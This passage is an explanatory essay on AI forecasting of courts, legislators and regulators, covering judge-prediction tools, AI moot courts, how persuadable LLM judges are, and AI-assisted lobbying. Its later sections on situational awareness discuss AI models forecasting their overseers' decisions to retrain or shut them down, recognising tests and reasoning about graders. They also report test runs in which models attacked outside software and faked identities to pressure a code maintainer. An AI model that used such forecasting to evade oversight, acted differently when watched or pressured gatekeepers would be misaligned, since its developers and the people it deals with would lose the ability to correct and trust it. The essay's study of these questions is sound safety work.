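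Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect people, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the earlier example, no single forecast could be correct for a company that buys filters only if its forecast is 50% or lower. But a forecaster with many such clients could be almost exactly right on average by telling a quarter of them 50% and the rest 51%, because half of them would then get licences. These forecasts would be of little use, since each client's real chance would be 80% with filters or 40% without them. Telling all of them 50% would be much less accurate, but they would all buy filters and 80% would get licences.

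More than one forecast of the same decision can also be accurate. Suppose several legislators want to be on the winning side. If a trusted forecaster gives a bill at least a 50% chance of passing, they support it, and it then has a 70% chance. If the forecast is lower, they oppose it, and it has a 30% chance. The forecaster can publish either 70% or 30% and be perfectly calibrated over many such bills. The expected Brier score is 0.21 either way, so nobody could tell from the forecaster's accuracy which outcome it preferred.

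To influence a decision this way, a forecaster needs an audience that trusts it and acts on its forecasts, but it doesn't need to lobby or be good at finding the pivotal member. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and is uneasy about highly accurate forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. A company with a stake in the bill could publish a forecast of 30% each time and still have an excellent forecasting record.

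## Are AI forecasts being used to win cases and lobby officials?

Lawyers use AI to predict how judges will rule and what they will ask, and campaigns use it to write to officials. None of the evidence so far shows that an AI forecast changed a real decision. The best-known claim comes from a lawyer who won a Supreme Court case, but most observers already expected the lawyer's side to win. There is better evidence that skilled argument sways AI systems acting as judges, and a party could copy such a system and practise on it.

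### Software that predicts judges

Companies have sold predictions of judges' rulings for several years. Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* described one product, Pre/Dicta, in 2023. Pre/Dicta looks for patterns in a judge's past civil rulings using about 120 facts, such as the judge's law school, net worth and record in cases where big law firms appear. It does not use the law or the facts of the case. Its chief executive, Dan Rabinowitz, said it was right 86% of the time, and 81% for new judges.

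Those are the company's own figures, and they mean little without a base rate. In Pre/Dicta's data, judges dismissed nearly 60% of lawsuits against corporations before the two sides had to exchange evidence. Someone who always guessed "dismissed" would be right almost 60% of the time for those rulings, but Axios doesn't specify which rulings the 86% covers. Zambrano's study of French custody appeals found only a modest benefit from knowing the judge.

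Software that makes predictions without analysing the case can't help a lawyer decide what to argue, but it can help with forum shopping, or filing a lawsuit where the judges are likely to be favourable. Lawyers have long done this without AI. In 2021 about a quarter of US patent lawsuits went to a single judge, Alan Albright, because anyone who filed in Waco, Texas, was sure to get him. In 2022 the court began assigning patent cases filed in Waco at random among a dozen judges.

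A more ordinary use is deciding whether to go to court. Mitu Gulati, a law professor, told Law360's *Shhh, What AI?* that if AI predicted a 2–1 loss before a particular panel of appeal judges, it would make sense to settle. Investors who fund lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings could use forecasts to choose which claims to back. These uses can change what a party receives and which disputes reach a judge, without changing how any judge rules.

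### The tariff argument

In November 2025, Neal Katyal argued against the government in *Learning Resources*, the tariff case, which his side won 6–3. In a TED talk released in May 2026, he credited four coaches, one of them an AI system built with the legal AI company Harvey. He said the system had been trained on everything the justices had written and every question they had asked at oral argument over 25 years.

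Reason's *Let's Talk about Neal Katyal's TED Talk* quotes Katyal's main claims about the system. He said it predicted that Justice Gorsuch would ask about the power to tax, Justice Kavanaugh about how tariffs differ from embargoes, and Justice Barrett about refunds. A month before the hearing, it also predicted a question from Barrett about licence fees, a match Katyal called "almost verbatim". He said it also suggested how Chief Justice Roberts could rule against the tariffs while protecting the Court as an institution.

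Katyal showed the audience some successful predictions but didn't give the total number. In *Some Technical Questions About SCOTUS AI*, Greil (2026), a law professor who has built a similar tool, asks how many questions the system predicted and how many of them came up. A system that wrote 500 questions could match several of the 50 or so that a lawyer faces and still be a poor guide to what to prepare. Greil also asks whether the system predicted anything that experienced lawyers had missed.

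Some of the predictions were easy. The case was about the power to tax. The licence-fee issue had already come up in the appeals court's opinion and in the government's brief, filed on 19 September. A system that had read those documents could have predicted the question in early October without 25 years of transcripts. Forms of the word "license" were used more than a hundred times at the hearing, and several justices pursued the subject. The prediction would be more impressive if the system hadn't seen the documents, but Katyal hasn't said whether it had.

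The suggestion about Roberts has a similar problem. Greil found that part of the chief justice's opinion closely followed an earlier trial court opinion, which in turn followed a motion by another team of lawyers. The winning argument was therefore already in the court files.

Predicting the licence question also did not guarantee a good answer. Josh Blackman, who attended the hearing and wrote the Reason article, says that Katyal asked Barrett to repeat the question and then had to correct his answer. Katyal also had no position when Gorsuch asked about Congress's constitutional power over trade with Native American tribes.

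The preparation probably did not decide the case. Lat (2026) writes in *Supremely Cringe* that most commentators had expected the government to lose. The government's odds on Polymarket had also fallen sharply before Katyal began speaking. In Bloomberg Government's *Katyal’s Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026), Gulati said it was "hard to imagine oral argument changed anybody's vote". Katyal himself credits the system in his talk with finding the route that Roberts took, but in his post promoting the talk he says that connecting with the justices won the argument, and that AI can't do this.

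Katyal told Lat that there was no financial relationship with Harvey and that the firm paid the normal price. Harvey names one other lawyer who used its software to prepare for a Supreme Court case, Matt Nelson in *Pung v. Isabella County*. The company plans to offer the tool to law schools. Xiao Wang, who directs a Supreme Court clinic at the University of Virginia, told Law360 that many lawyers use such tools without saying so. Lawyers who prepare with AI and lose also have little reason to discuss it publicly, so the known examples are a poor sample.

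### How realistic are simulated justices?

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), at Princeton and Stanford, tested this kind of preparation more carefully in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*. Lawyers traditionally rehearse in a moot court, a practice hearing in which colleagues play the judges. Rich clients can hire former judges, while some lawyers practise in front of a mirror with index cards. The researchers wanted to know whether language models could offer a cheap alternative.

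The researchers used 62 Supreme Court cases argued in the first half of 2024. In each test, they gave a model the facts, the legal question, the transcript up to that point and the name of the justice who spoke next, and the model had to write what that justice would say. They tried five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three prompts. In the first, they told the model to play the justice. In the second, they added a profile of the justice's philosophy and politics, and in the third they also told the model to pick at logical errors, as a moot-court judge would. They also turned three of the models into agents that could search the case file and look up the justice's voting record.

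Raters compared pairs of remarks, some simulated and some real, and chose the more realistic one. Counting a tie as half a win, the Gemini agent won 56% of its comparisons, three other simulators won between 49% and 55%, and the justices' real remarks won only 41%. This doesn't mean the models were better than the justices, because real justices spend some of their time on procedure and housekeeping, which is duller to read than a pointed legal question. None of the raters had argued an appeal.

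For 30 stretches of argument, each simulator read the lawyer's opening statement and wrote questions for all nine justices to ask, repeating the exercise three times. Another model checked how many of the issues in the real transcript those questions covered. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues, but when a question had to cover every part of an issue, the best simulator managed only 41%. In a tax case, for example, the real issue was whether a decision by the tax authority's appeals office was formally binding or informal. One simulated question was why the decision couldn't be appealed, which is on the right subject but would leave a lawyer only half prepared.

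The 60% figure measures how many real issues the simulator found. It doesn't account for questions on subjects the justices never raised, which a busy lawyer would want to know about. Greil noticed the same gap in Katyal's account.

The simulators asked fewer kinds of question than the justices. Most of the simulators' questions fell into one or two categories, such as criticising an argument or asking how far a legal rule would reach. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues add in *Facts & Fictions* that the simulators almost never posed hypothetical cases, which justices often use to find where a lawyer's rule fails.

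**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to go along with the user when it should object. To test for it, the researchers rewrote the lawyer's last answer so that a real justice would surely react. In some versions the lawyer was rude, in others he or she made a political provocation, and in others he or she switched sides and began arguing for the opponent. The best simulators objected to rudeness less than 40% of the time, and to the other two less than 10% of the time. Yet their questions were generally more hostile in tone than the justices' questions. A lawyer could therefore go through a tough-sounding rehearsal without learning that one answer had conceded the case.

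The simulators were better at finding bad reasoning. The best caught more than 80% of the errors in seven of ten categories, though all of them did poorly at detecting misleading numbers and unrepresentative samples.

Several of the models came out in 2025, after the transcripts were public, so they may have learned some of the real questions in training. Newer models may do better. The study didn't test whether practising with a simulator improves a lawyer's performance or the client's chances of winning.

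### Claude as the advocate

Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who argued *Williams v. Reed* at the Supreme Court in October 2024, later tested AI as an advocate in the same case. In July 2025, he gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the main precedents and some tips on advocacy, and asked it to answer the justices' questions from the hearing. A synthetic voice then read out the answers between recordings of the real questions.

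In *Automating oral argument*, Unikowsky concludes that a "robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate". Claude's answers were clear, and a few made clever points that hadn't occurred to Unikowsky. Claude sometimes missed the point of a question, as human lawyers do.

The justices were responding to Unikowsky's answers, so Claude never faced a follow-up to its own. Unikowsky left out a couple of questions that made no sense after what Claude had said, and tidied the transcript. The hearing had also been public for months before Anthropic released the model, so Claude may have learned from the original answers or from the Court's decision. No judge ruled on Claude's argument, so the experiment shows that a model can produce good answers, but not that they would win votes.

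Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, repeated the test with a newer model on *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, a case in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In one answer, the model immediately gave arguments that the government's lawyer had made only after a judge pressed for them. But when a question misstated what an earlier case had decided, the model based its answer on the error.

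They also asked a model to write questions for the judges to ask. People at a judicial conference who saw one real and one generated question were split over which was which. However, the generated questions covered each issue about as much as the briefs did. Judges often ask at hearings about what the lawyers have avoided, so a lawyer who prepared only with these questions might miss the most dangerous ones.

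Unikowsky thinks briefs usually matter more than oral argument, and that AI would most help people with weak lawyers or none. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Help You Win in Court?* describes a Californian without a lawyer who overturned a $55,000 judgment on appeal using only AI tools, but nothing in the account suggests that predicting the judges played any part.

### When the judge is a language model

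In March 2026 Unikowsky returned to the Supreme Court in an arbitration case. Justice Alito asked whether the Court should let Claude decide it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. People laughed, and Unikowsky said no. The Court has been slow to adopt AI. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) contrasts Katyal's custom system with Justice Thomas's remark about AI, "I don't even know what that is." Lower courts are less wary. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges that Ho and Martin cite, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 22% used one weekly or daily.

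Some institutions now use AI to help decide cases. In late 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing, and a human arbitrator reviews its work. This raises the question of how easily a clever argument can sway an AI judge.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how persuadable language models are as judges, using 15 hard cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real appeal judges had disagreed. Four language models of varying skill acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, then read one argument for each side and picked a winner.

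Each advocate argued both sides of the cases, so if the quality of the argument made no difference, each should have won about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that result:

persuadability = |wins by advocate 1 − wins by advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points above an even split. Every judge could be persuaded to some degree. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, and the best advocate beat the worst from 63% to over 90% of the time.

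A win rate above 50% isn't a fault in itself, because a human judge should also respond to a better argument. Two other tests help show whether a judge is weighing the arguments. In one, the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. In the other, the judge first ruled without hearing any arguments, and the researchers then gave it only an argument against that ruling.

| AI judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Ruling changed when the order was swapped | Ruling changed after a one-sided argument |
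|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 27% | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano's rulings seem to have been the least swayed by the better advocate, as the first column shows, mainly because the model couldn't identify the better argument. Swapping the order changed its ruling 58% of the time, more often than if it had tossed a coin.

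Some of the changes after swapping the order of the arguments may be ordinary inconsistency. With no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92% of the time, so two runs of the same case would disagree 8–15% of the time. Its rulings changed after 11% of swaps, which is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time, which implies that two runs would disagree only 3–6% of the time, so order probably did affect its rulings.

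Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its ruling 55% of the time when the prompt included that ruling, compared with 11% when the prompt contained only the facts and the opposing argument. A party asking such a system to reconsider would therefore do well to include the original decision.

The content of an argument seems to matter as well as its style. In eight match-ups, a model that had seen a summary of the lawyers' real arguments faced the same model without the summary. The version with the summary won more often in all eight, though usually by a small margin.

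A party facing a human board gets only one hearing. If a language model makes the decision, a party that can run the same model can try a thousand drafts in private, measure the effect of each change instead of predicting it, and file the draft that wins most often. Suttle and Lillis didn't test this kind of search, but their results suggest it could improve a party's chances.

Copying an AI judge is harder in practice, because the party would need the same version of the model, the same instructions and a good guess at what the other side will say. The other side could be rehearsing too. A private model would be even harder to copy. South Korea's Supreme Court, for example, is developing a sentencing model trained on internal court data, which outsiders couldn't simply download.

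Litigants may also be able to exploit human judges' use of AI. Ho and Martin cite research showing that models' answers about the ordinary meaning of a legal phrase depend heavily on how the question is worded. A lawyer could try many wordings and show the court only the helpful answer. Ho and Martin also warn that an AI company involved in a lawsuit could learn from the judge's prompts if the judge used its product. Those prompts might reveal more about the coming ruling than the judge's past votes.

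### Lobbying

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) describes the first experiment with a language model as a lobbyist. John Nay had a GPT-3.5 model judge whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies, which is a simpler task than predicting votes. When the model judged a bill relevant, it drafted a letter asking the sponsor for changes. Its relevance judgments were correct 75% of the time, compared with 71% for always answering "irrelevant" and 52% for the previous model. Nay didn't measure whether the letters would persuade anyone.

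Later that year, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued in *MIT Technology Review* that AI could search for tiny changes to a law that would be worth a lot to one client and that hardly anyone else would notice. A waste company, for instance, might profit if a bill charged an annual fee per operator instead of per site. An AI system could generate thousands of such edits, estimate what each would be worth, and predict which legislators might put one into a bill.

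The first two steps look feasible because they mostly require reading laws and doing arithmetic. The last step requires a causal forecast about a particular politician, which is the task with the least evidence that current systems can do it.

Sceptics can reply that lobbyists already know what they want and that the hard part is getting someone to listen, and there is good evidence for this. In a 2016 study, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the offices learned that the people attending were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part. In a 2012 study, lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, even though they knew as much about Congress as before.

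Prediction is still useful to lobbyists, even though money and access matter a great deal. A lobbyist who can get only five meetings gains from knowing which five legislators are undecided. Companies such as FiscalNote have sold lobbyists forecasts about bills for years. If AI improves these forecasts, the clients who benefit most may be those who already have the contacts to use them.

Campaigns can also use AI to write to officials in bulk. In a 2020 field experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Legislators answered emails written by GPT-3, an early model, almost as often as those written by people (15.4% versus 17.3%), though a reply doesn't mean that an email influenced a vote.

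Southern California's air-quality agency proposed rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing them through CiviClick, a platform that advertises its use of AI, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. When the agency contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they hadn't written anything. In June 2025 its board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

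The vote was close enough that the comments may have changed the result. But businesses and local officials also opposed the rules, and nobody can say how the board would have voted without the comments. Even if they did change the result, sending thousands of comments doesn't require predicting how board members will vote, so the campaign is better evidence of AI's ability to produce text than of its ability to forecast decisions.

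AI can also read public comments in bulk, which may help someone challenge a regulator in court. US agencies have to respond to significant objections when they change a rule, and a court may overturn the change if they don't. Ho and Martin asked an agent running on Claude Fable 5 to examine the repeal of some environmental regulations, which had drawn 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes it found and read more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a memo on whether the agency had answered certain legal objections. It looked at only the top ten results of each search, so it may have missed important comments. A lawyer could still use such a memo to decide what to challenge, without having to predict anyone's vote.

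### Why an effect would be hard to see

An individual win by someone who used a forecast doesn't show that the forecast changed the decision, because nobody can see how the same case would have ended without it. A fair test would be to give forecasts to a randomly chosen half of a large group of lawyers or lobbyists and compare their results with the other half's.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose forecasts raised a litigant's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, the gain in the earlier example of choosing between three courts. The trial would need more than 4,300 cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Supreme Court would take well over a century to decide enough cases. Ordinary civil courts, benefits tribunals and immigration courts decide enough for such a trial, and the people who appear there are also less likely to have a lawyer who already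 knows the judge.

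## What does this skill reveal about an AI system's situational awareness?

Skill at predicting institutions is by itself weak evidence of situational awareness, because a program can predict a court's decisions without having any information about what the program is or who runs it. The two abilities matter more in combination, because an AI system with aims of its own might need to predict whether its developer, a regulator or a court would decide to retrain it or switch it off.

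### Knowing a fact and knowing that it applies to you

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) set three conditions for situational awareness. The model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and release models like it. It must be able to recognise which of those stages it is in. It must also connect these facts to itself (self-locating knowledge).

They explain the last condition with a story about Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia. Pitt reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He now knows this, but won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know that AI companies hold a safety review before each release, and even predict how those reviews turn out, without connecting any of this to itself.

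Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a related idea called strategic awareness. A planning system has it if its model of the world is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a person could. The Go-playing program AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. The system also has to use its model of the world in its own plans, so a chatbot doesn't qualify just by writing a good essay about what would happen if it resisted shutdown.

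Situational awareness and strategic awareness are close enough that *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) substitutes the first for the second in Carlsmith's argument. But a model could recognise that it is being tested without knowing what its developer would do if it failed. Carlsmith's question about being turned off is largely about institutions, because the answer depends on who would notice, who has the authority to act and what they would decide. It is also a causal question, and AI systems have generally been worse at those than at plain forecasting.

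Forecasting was part of situational awareness before anyone applied the term to AI. According to *AI Awareness* (2025), the classical account in cognitive science has three parts: perceiving your surroundings, understanding them, and projecting what will happen next. Studies of language models mostly test other abilities, such as telling training from real use, spotting a danger, or adjusting behaviour to the setting.

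### What the tests ask, and how models score

The best-known test is the Situational Awareness Dataset, or SAD, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. It has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. According to TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness*, the questions test whether a model can recognise text it wrote, predict its own behaviour, tell a test from real use, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is.

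TakeoverBench lists scores on a shorter version, SAD-mini. The weakest models scored about 40%, GPT-4o scored 59% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85%. The list is a year out of date, since its newest model is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. More capable models don't always score higher. DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model from January 2025, scored 56%, the same as a small Claude model from 2023.

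More recent evidence is mostly about whether models recognise a test, which is one part of situational awareness. Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer them to be honest about it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, voiced such suspicions significantly more often than its earlier models.

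OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two of its models on the same 54,218 tasks, which the company rebuilt from its staff's past work with a coding agent. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates for Astra in its own scenarios, with 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Realism probably explains part of the gap, since OpenAI started from real work and Apollo built situations meant to tempt the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI's next version showed even more signs of awareness, and expects future versions always to recognise tests unless the company changes course.

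These rates count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, not how often it is right. A model that did so in every conversation would have a rate of 100%, but would be no better at telling tests from real use than one that never did. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures accuracy more directly. It gives 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asks each for the probability that a transcript comes from a test. The leading models did much better than chance at telling the two apart, but they disagreed on most of the transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office work. On these, GPT-5.4 tended to give more weight to how realistic the task was, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to give more weight to explicit signs of a test. Judging a transcript is still a little different from recognising one's own situation, because the model is reading a conversation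 it isn't part of.

Developers have begun to treat situational awareness as a safety matter in its own right. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now has a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels are thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and reaching one triggers a risk assessment.

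### Why predicting institutions might matter

The argument for a link starts with an AI system that has an aim its developer doesn't share, such as finishing a task the developer wants to stop. Whether it succeeds depends on other people's decisions. A review committee decides whether to release it, managers decide whether to retrain it, and a regulator or a court may order changes. If the system plans ahead, it will do better with accurate forecasts of those decisions. AI systems are getting better at predicting courts, legislatures and central banks, so on this argument they are acquiring one of the skills that such a system would need.

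The argument holds if the system has such an aim, but skill at forecasting doesn't give it one. Better forecasts could also make the system more cautious. If it correctly predicted that its developer would notice any resistance and shut it down permanently, it would have a reason not to resist. Good forecasting is more dangerous where oversight is weak, because the system would correctly conclude that resistance would succeed.

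The argument also assumes that skill at predicting courts carries over to predicting the people who oversee an AI system, which is doubtful.

### From a public court to a private committee

The best published model of the Supreme Court learned from about nine thousand votes and had the briefs and a transcript of the hearing for each case. A company's release committee might meet a few times a year, keep its minutes private and approve nearly everything. If it has refused only one of the last 20 AI models, a forecaster has almost no evidence about what leads to a refusal, the decision an AI system with its own aims would most need to foresee.

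The rules can also change quickly. OpenAI tightened its controls after a security incident in 2026 and added alignment tests that a model must pass before its staff can use it. A forecaster that had learned from the company's earlier decisions would have had no information about these tests.

But AI developers publish a lot about how they make these decisions, including safety frameworks and long reports on each model. A model may have read these documents in training, and Berglund and colleagues tested whether models can use what they read this way. They trained models on descriptions of seven made-up chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", but no examples of the chatbots' replies. They then prompted the models to answer a question as Pangolin would, without mentioning German.

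The models failed when each description appeared in only one wording. When the researchers supplied 300 paraphrases of each, the models often answered correctly, and larger models did better. They sometimes succeeded even when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, which required combining two facts. The experiment used GPT-3 and the first Llama models, which are very weak by current standards. A current model could presumably apply a published safety framework that it had read about many times, at least where the framework settles the question. The framework would help it less with close calls left to the committee's judgment.

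A model may also have better information about its developer than an outsider does. OpenAI's staff already use its models on internal code and documents, as the rebuilt tasks show. Private minutes are hard for a journalist or a rival company to get, but a system that works inside the developer may be able to read them. How well an AI system could predict its own developer's decisions may therefore depend more on which files it can read than on how well it predicts courts.

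### From knowing about institutions to knowing one's place in them

The model that Ruger and colleagues built to predict Supreme Court decisions was a short series of simple questions, and nobody would credit it with situational awareness. Carlsmith similarly lists predicting human responses among the tasks that don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level AI had reached by 2021.

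A language model can also predict decisions well without doing especially well on a test of situational awareness. GPT-4o ran the simulated Federal Reserve committee that got 91% of interest-rate decisions right, but it scored 59% on SAD-mini, slightly below the 61% of an older version of GPT-4. The comparison is loose, because the Fed simulation gave GPT-4o a great deal of economic data and the test gave it none. Still, it would probably have been hard to guess one score from the other.

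Forecasting a decision about oneself takes both abilities. Suppose a committee is deciding whether to release a model after a safety test. The chance of release is

P(release) = P(pass) × P(release | pass) + P(fail) × P(release | fail)

In an invented case, the committee releases 95% of models that pass and 20% of those that fail. A model that expects to pass with 90% probability would estimate its chance of release as 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%. If its real chance of passing is only 50%, its real chance of release is 57.5%. The model would be 30 points too optimistic because it misjudged its own behaviour, even though it knew the committee's release rates exactly. Someone who knew the model well but had never heard of the committee would instead get the release rates wrong.

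### Ability and inclination

A model that could predict its overseers perfectly might use the forecasts only to do its job. For example, a coding agent that expects a reviewer to reject a change can fix the problem before submitting it, and most developers would want it to. Harmful uses of the skill can start from the same forecast and differ only in what the model does next, so a test of forecasting can't be used to distinguish them from helpful ones.

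The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that changing GPT-6 Astra's instructions greatly changed its behaviour, though its ability stayed the same. The institute gave the model simulated cybersecurity challenges that were hard to solve by permitted means. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected what the model did.

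According to Pinsent Masons, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 in a separate 2026 test offered malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access on and misuse filters off (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The Record reports that the cases documented by METR, another testing organisation, had targeted automated graders rather than people.

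A maintainer who approves or rejects code is a gatekeeper, like a licensing board, so the incident is evidence that a model may be willing to put improper pressure on a gatekeeper. It isn't evidence of forecasting skill, because inventing supporters is an obvious tactic that requires no particular insight into the maintainer, and here it didn't work.

Evidence about how models behave can lead a company to change a risk rating even if its view of its safeguards and its models' skills stays the same. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". In its August risk report, the company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

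### Testing a model on decisions about itself

Some existing tests come close to asking a model for forecasts about itself. SAD asks models to predict their own behaviour, but not what anyone will decide because of it. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), another test called SA-Bench has a "future projection" level, which is closer to forecasting.

OpenAI also tracks what it calls metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its work. Such reasoning is a crude forecast of a decision about the model. In one cybersecurity test, Astra's metagaming seems to have been largely about whether the testers had deliberately made the task impossible. But OpenAI measures how often this reasoning appears, not how accurate it is, so a model could have a high rate even if all its guesses about its graders were wrong.

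A more direct test would ask a model whether its developer will release it by a certain date, or whether a regulator will open an inquiry into it. But if the question names the model, the model can answer it by ordinary forecasting, without recognising that the question is about itself.

Suppose a model gets 80% of such questions about itself right. If it also gets 80% on similar questions about a competitor's model, general knowledge of AI companies is enough to explain the score. If it gets only 65% on those, the extra 15 points might come from self-knowledge or from training data that contains more about its own developer. Giving a competitor's model the same documents and having it forecast the same decisions would help. If that model also scored 80%, the first one would have shown no special knowledge of itself.

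A model's forecast about itself can also be self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that its own release will be delayed and then does badly in its safety tests, a correct prediction won't show whether the model foresaw the delay or caused it.

If a model can tell it is being tested, a low forecasting score could mean either that it can't predict its developer or that it didn't try. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that average test scores can't reveal how differently a model behaves outside tests. For example, two models might both refuse 95% of harmful requests during testing, while in real use one refuses 95% and the other only 70%. A high forecasting score on many decisions that haven't been made yet would be better evidence of ability, because a model can't score high by holding back.

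## How should the capability be tested?

A fair test uses forecasts of decisions nobody has made yet, compares them with forecasts from the best simple methods, and covers enough cases to separate skill from luck. Testing whether the forecasts help anyone change a decision requires a separate trial.

### Forecast first, then wait

The surest way to make sure a model has no access to the decision is to get its prediction before the decision is made. For this reason, National Law Review published the three legal platforms' predictions in *Chatrie* before the ruling. After the ruling, the opinion and commentary would have started appearing in legal databases and search results, and nobody could have been sure that a platform was using only the case papers.

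Before collecting any forecasts, the tester should fix the list of cases, such as every case the Court will hear that term. This prevents the tester from dropping cases that the model gets wrong. The tester should also fix the model version, the prompt, the documents and the number of attempts. Otherwise someone could run a model 20 times and report only the best run.

The forecasts also need a date that outsiders can check. Publishing them immediately provides one, but the parties or even the decision-makers might then read them and react. A tester can avoid this by publishing only a hash, a short code that a program computes from the file of forecasts. Changing a single digit in the file would change the code, so when the tester releases the file after the ruling, anyone can confirm that it is the original.

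ForecastBench's rules prevent two other kinds of cheating. Karger and colleagues give AI teams the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, and ask too many for people to answer by hand. Teams also can't gain by skipping hard questions, because ForecastBench replaces a missing forecast with the market's price, or with 50% if there is no market. In a court test, the base rate would be a better replacement than 50%.

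### When only past decisions are available

Tests on old cases risk two kinds of leakage, which *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) separates because they need different checks. Feature leakage comes through the material the model receives, and parametric leakage comes through its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Removing later documents from the inputs therefore does not prevent parametric leakage.

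Search engines are a major source of the first kind. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* describes an audit of Google searches for 393 past questions, with results limited to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. Leakage was worse with DuckDuckGo. One leaking page, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles, had a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another listed conflicts between the United States and Iran up to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that there hadn't been one.

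Developers can add further safeguards against leaked answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that filters searches by date, uses a language model to check the results for leaks, applies the same date limit to its other tools, and blocks the sites that publish the answers.

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured how much a similar check helps. They split a model's written explanation into single claims, estimated how much each claim moved the forecast, and looked up when it became public. On questions too recent to be in the models' training data, 17–19% of the reasoning behind forecasts made with date-filtered search came from information published after the cutoff date. Checking every claim and discarding the late ones cut this to 3–4%. The method can't catch a leaked fact that influenced the forecast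 but didn't appear in the explanation. For court cases, turning search off and supplying only the dated filings is safer.

Leakage through the weights is harder to remove, but a tester can look for signs of it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, use a recall query. They gave a Llama model only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure of recall is

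recall = P(up) + P(down)

The prompt contained no news, so a confident answer had to come from training. For the day in July 2020 when Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. Average recall was well above zero for the years covered by the training data, then fell almost to zero right after that period.

Gao and colleagues then gave the model news headlines and asked it to predict share prices. Its predictions were more accurate where recall was high. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the link between the prediction and the next day's return was about a third stronger. This effect disappeared for dates after the training data ended, which suggests that some of the earlier accuracy came from memory.

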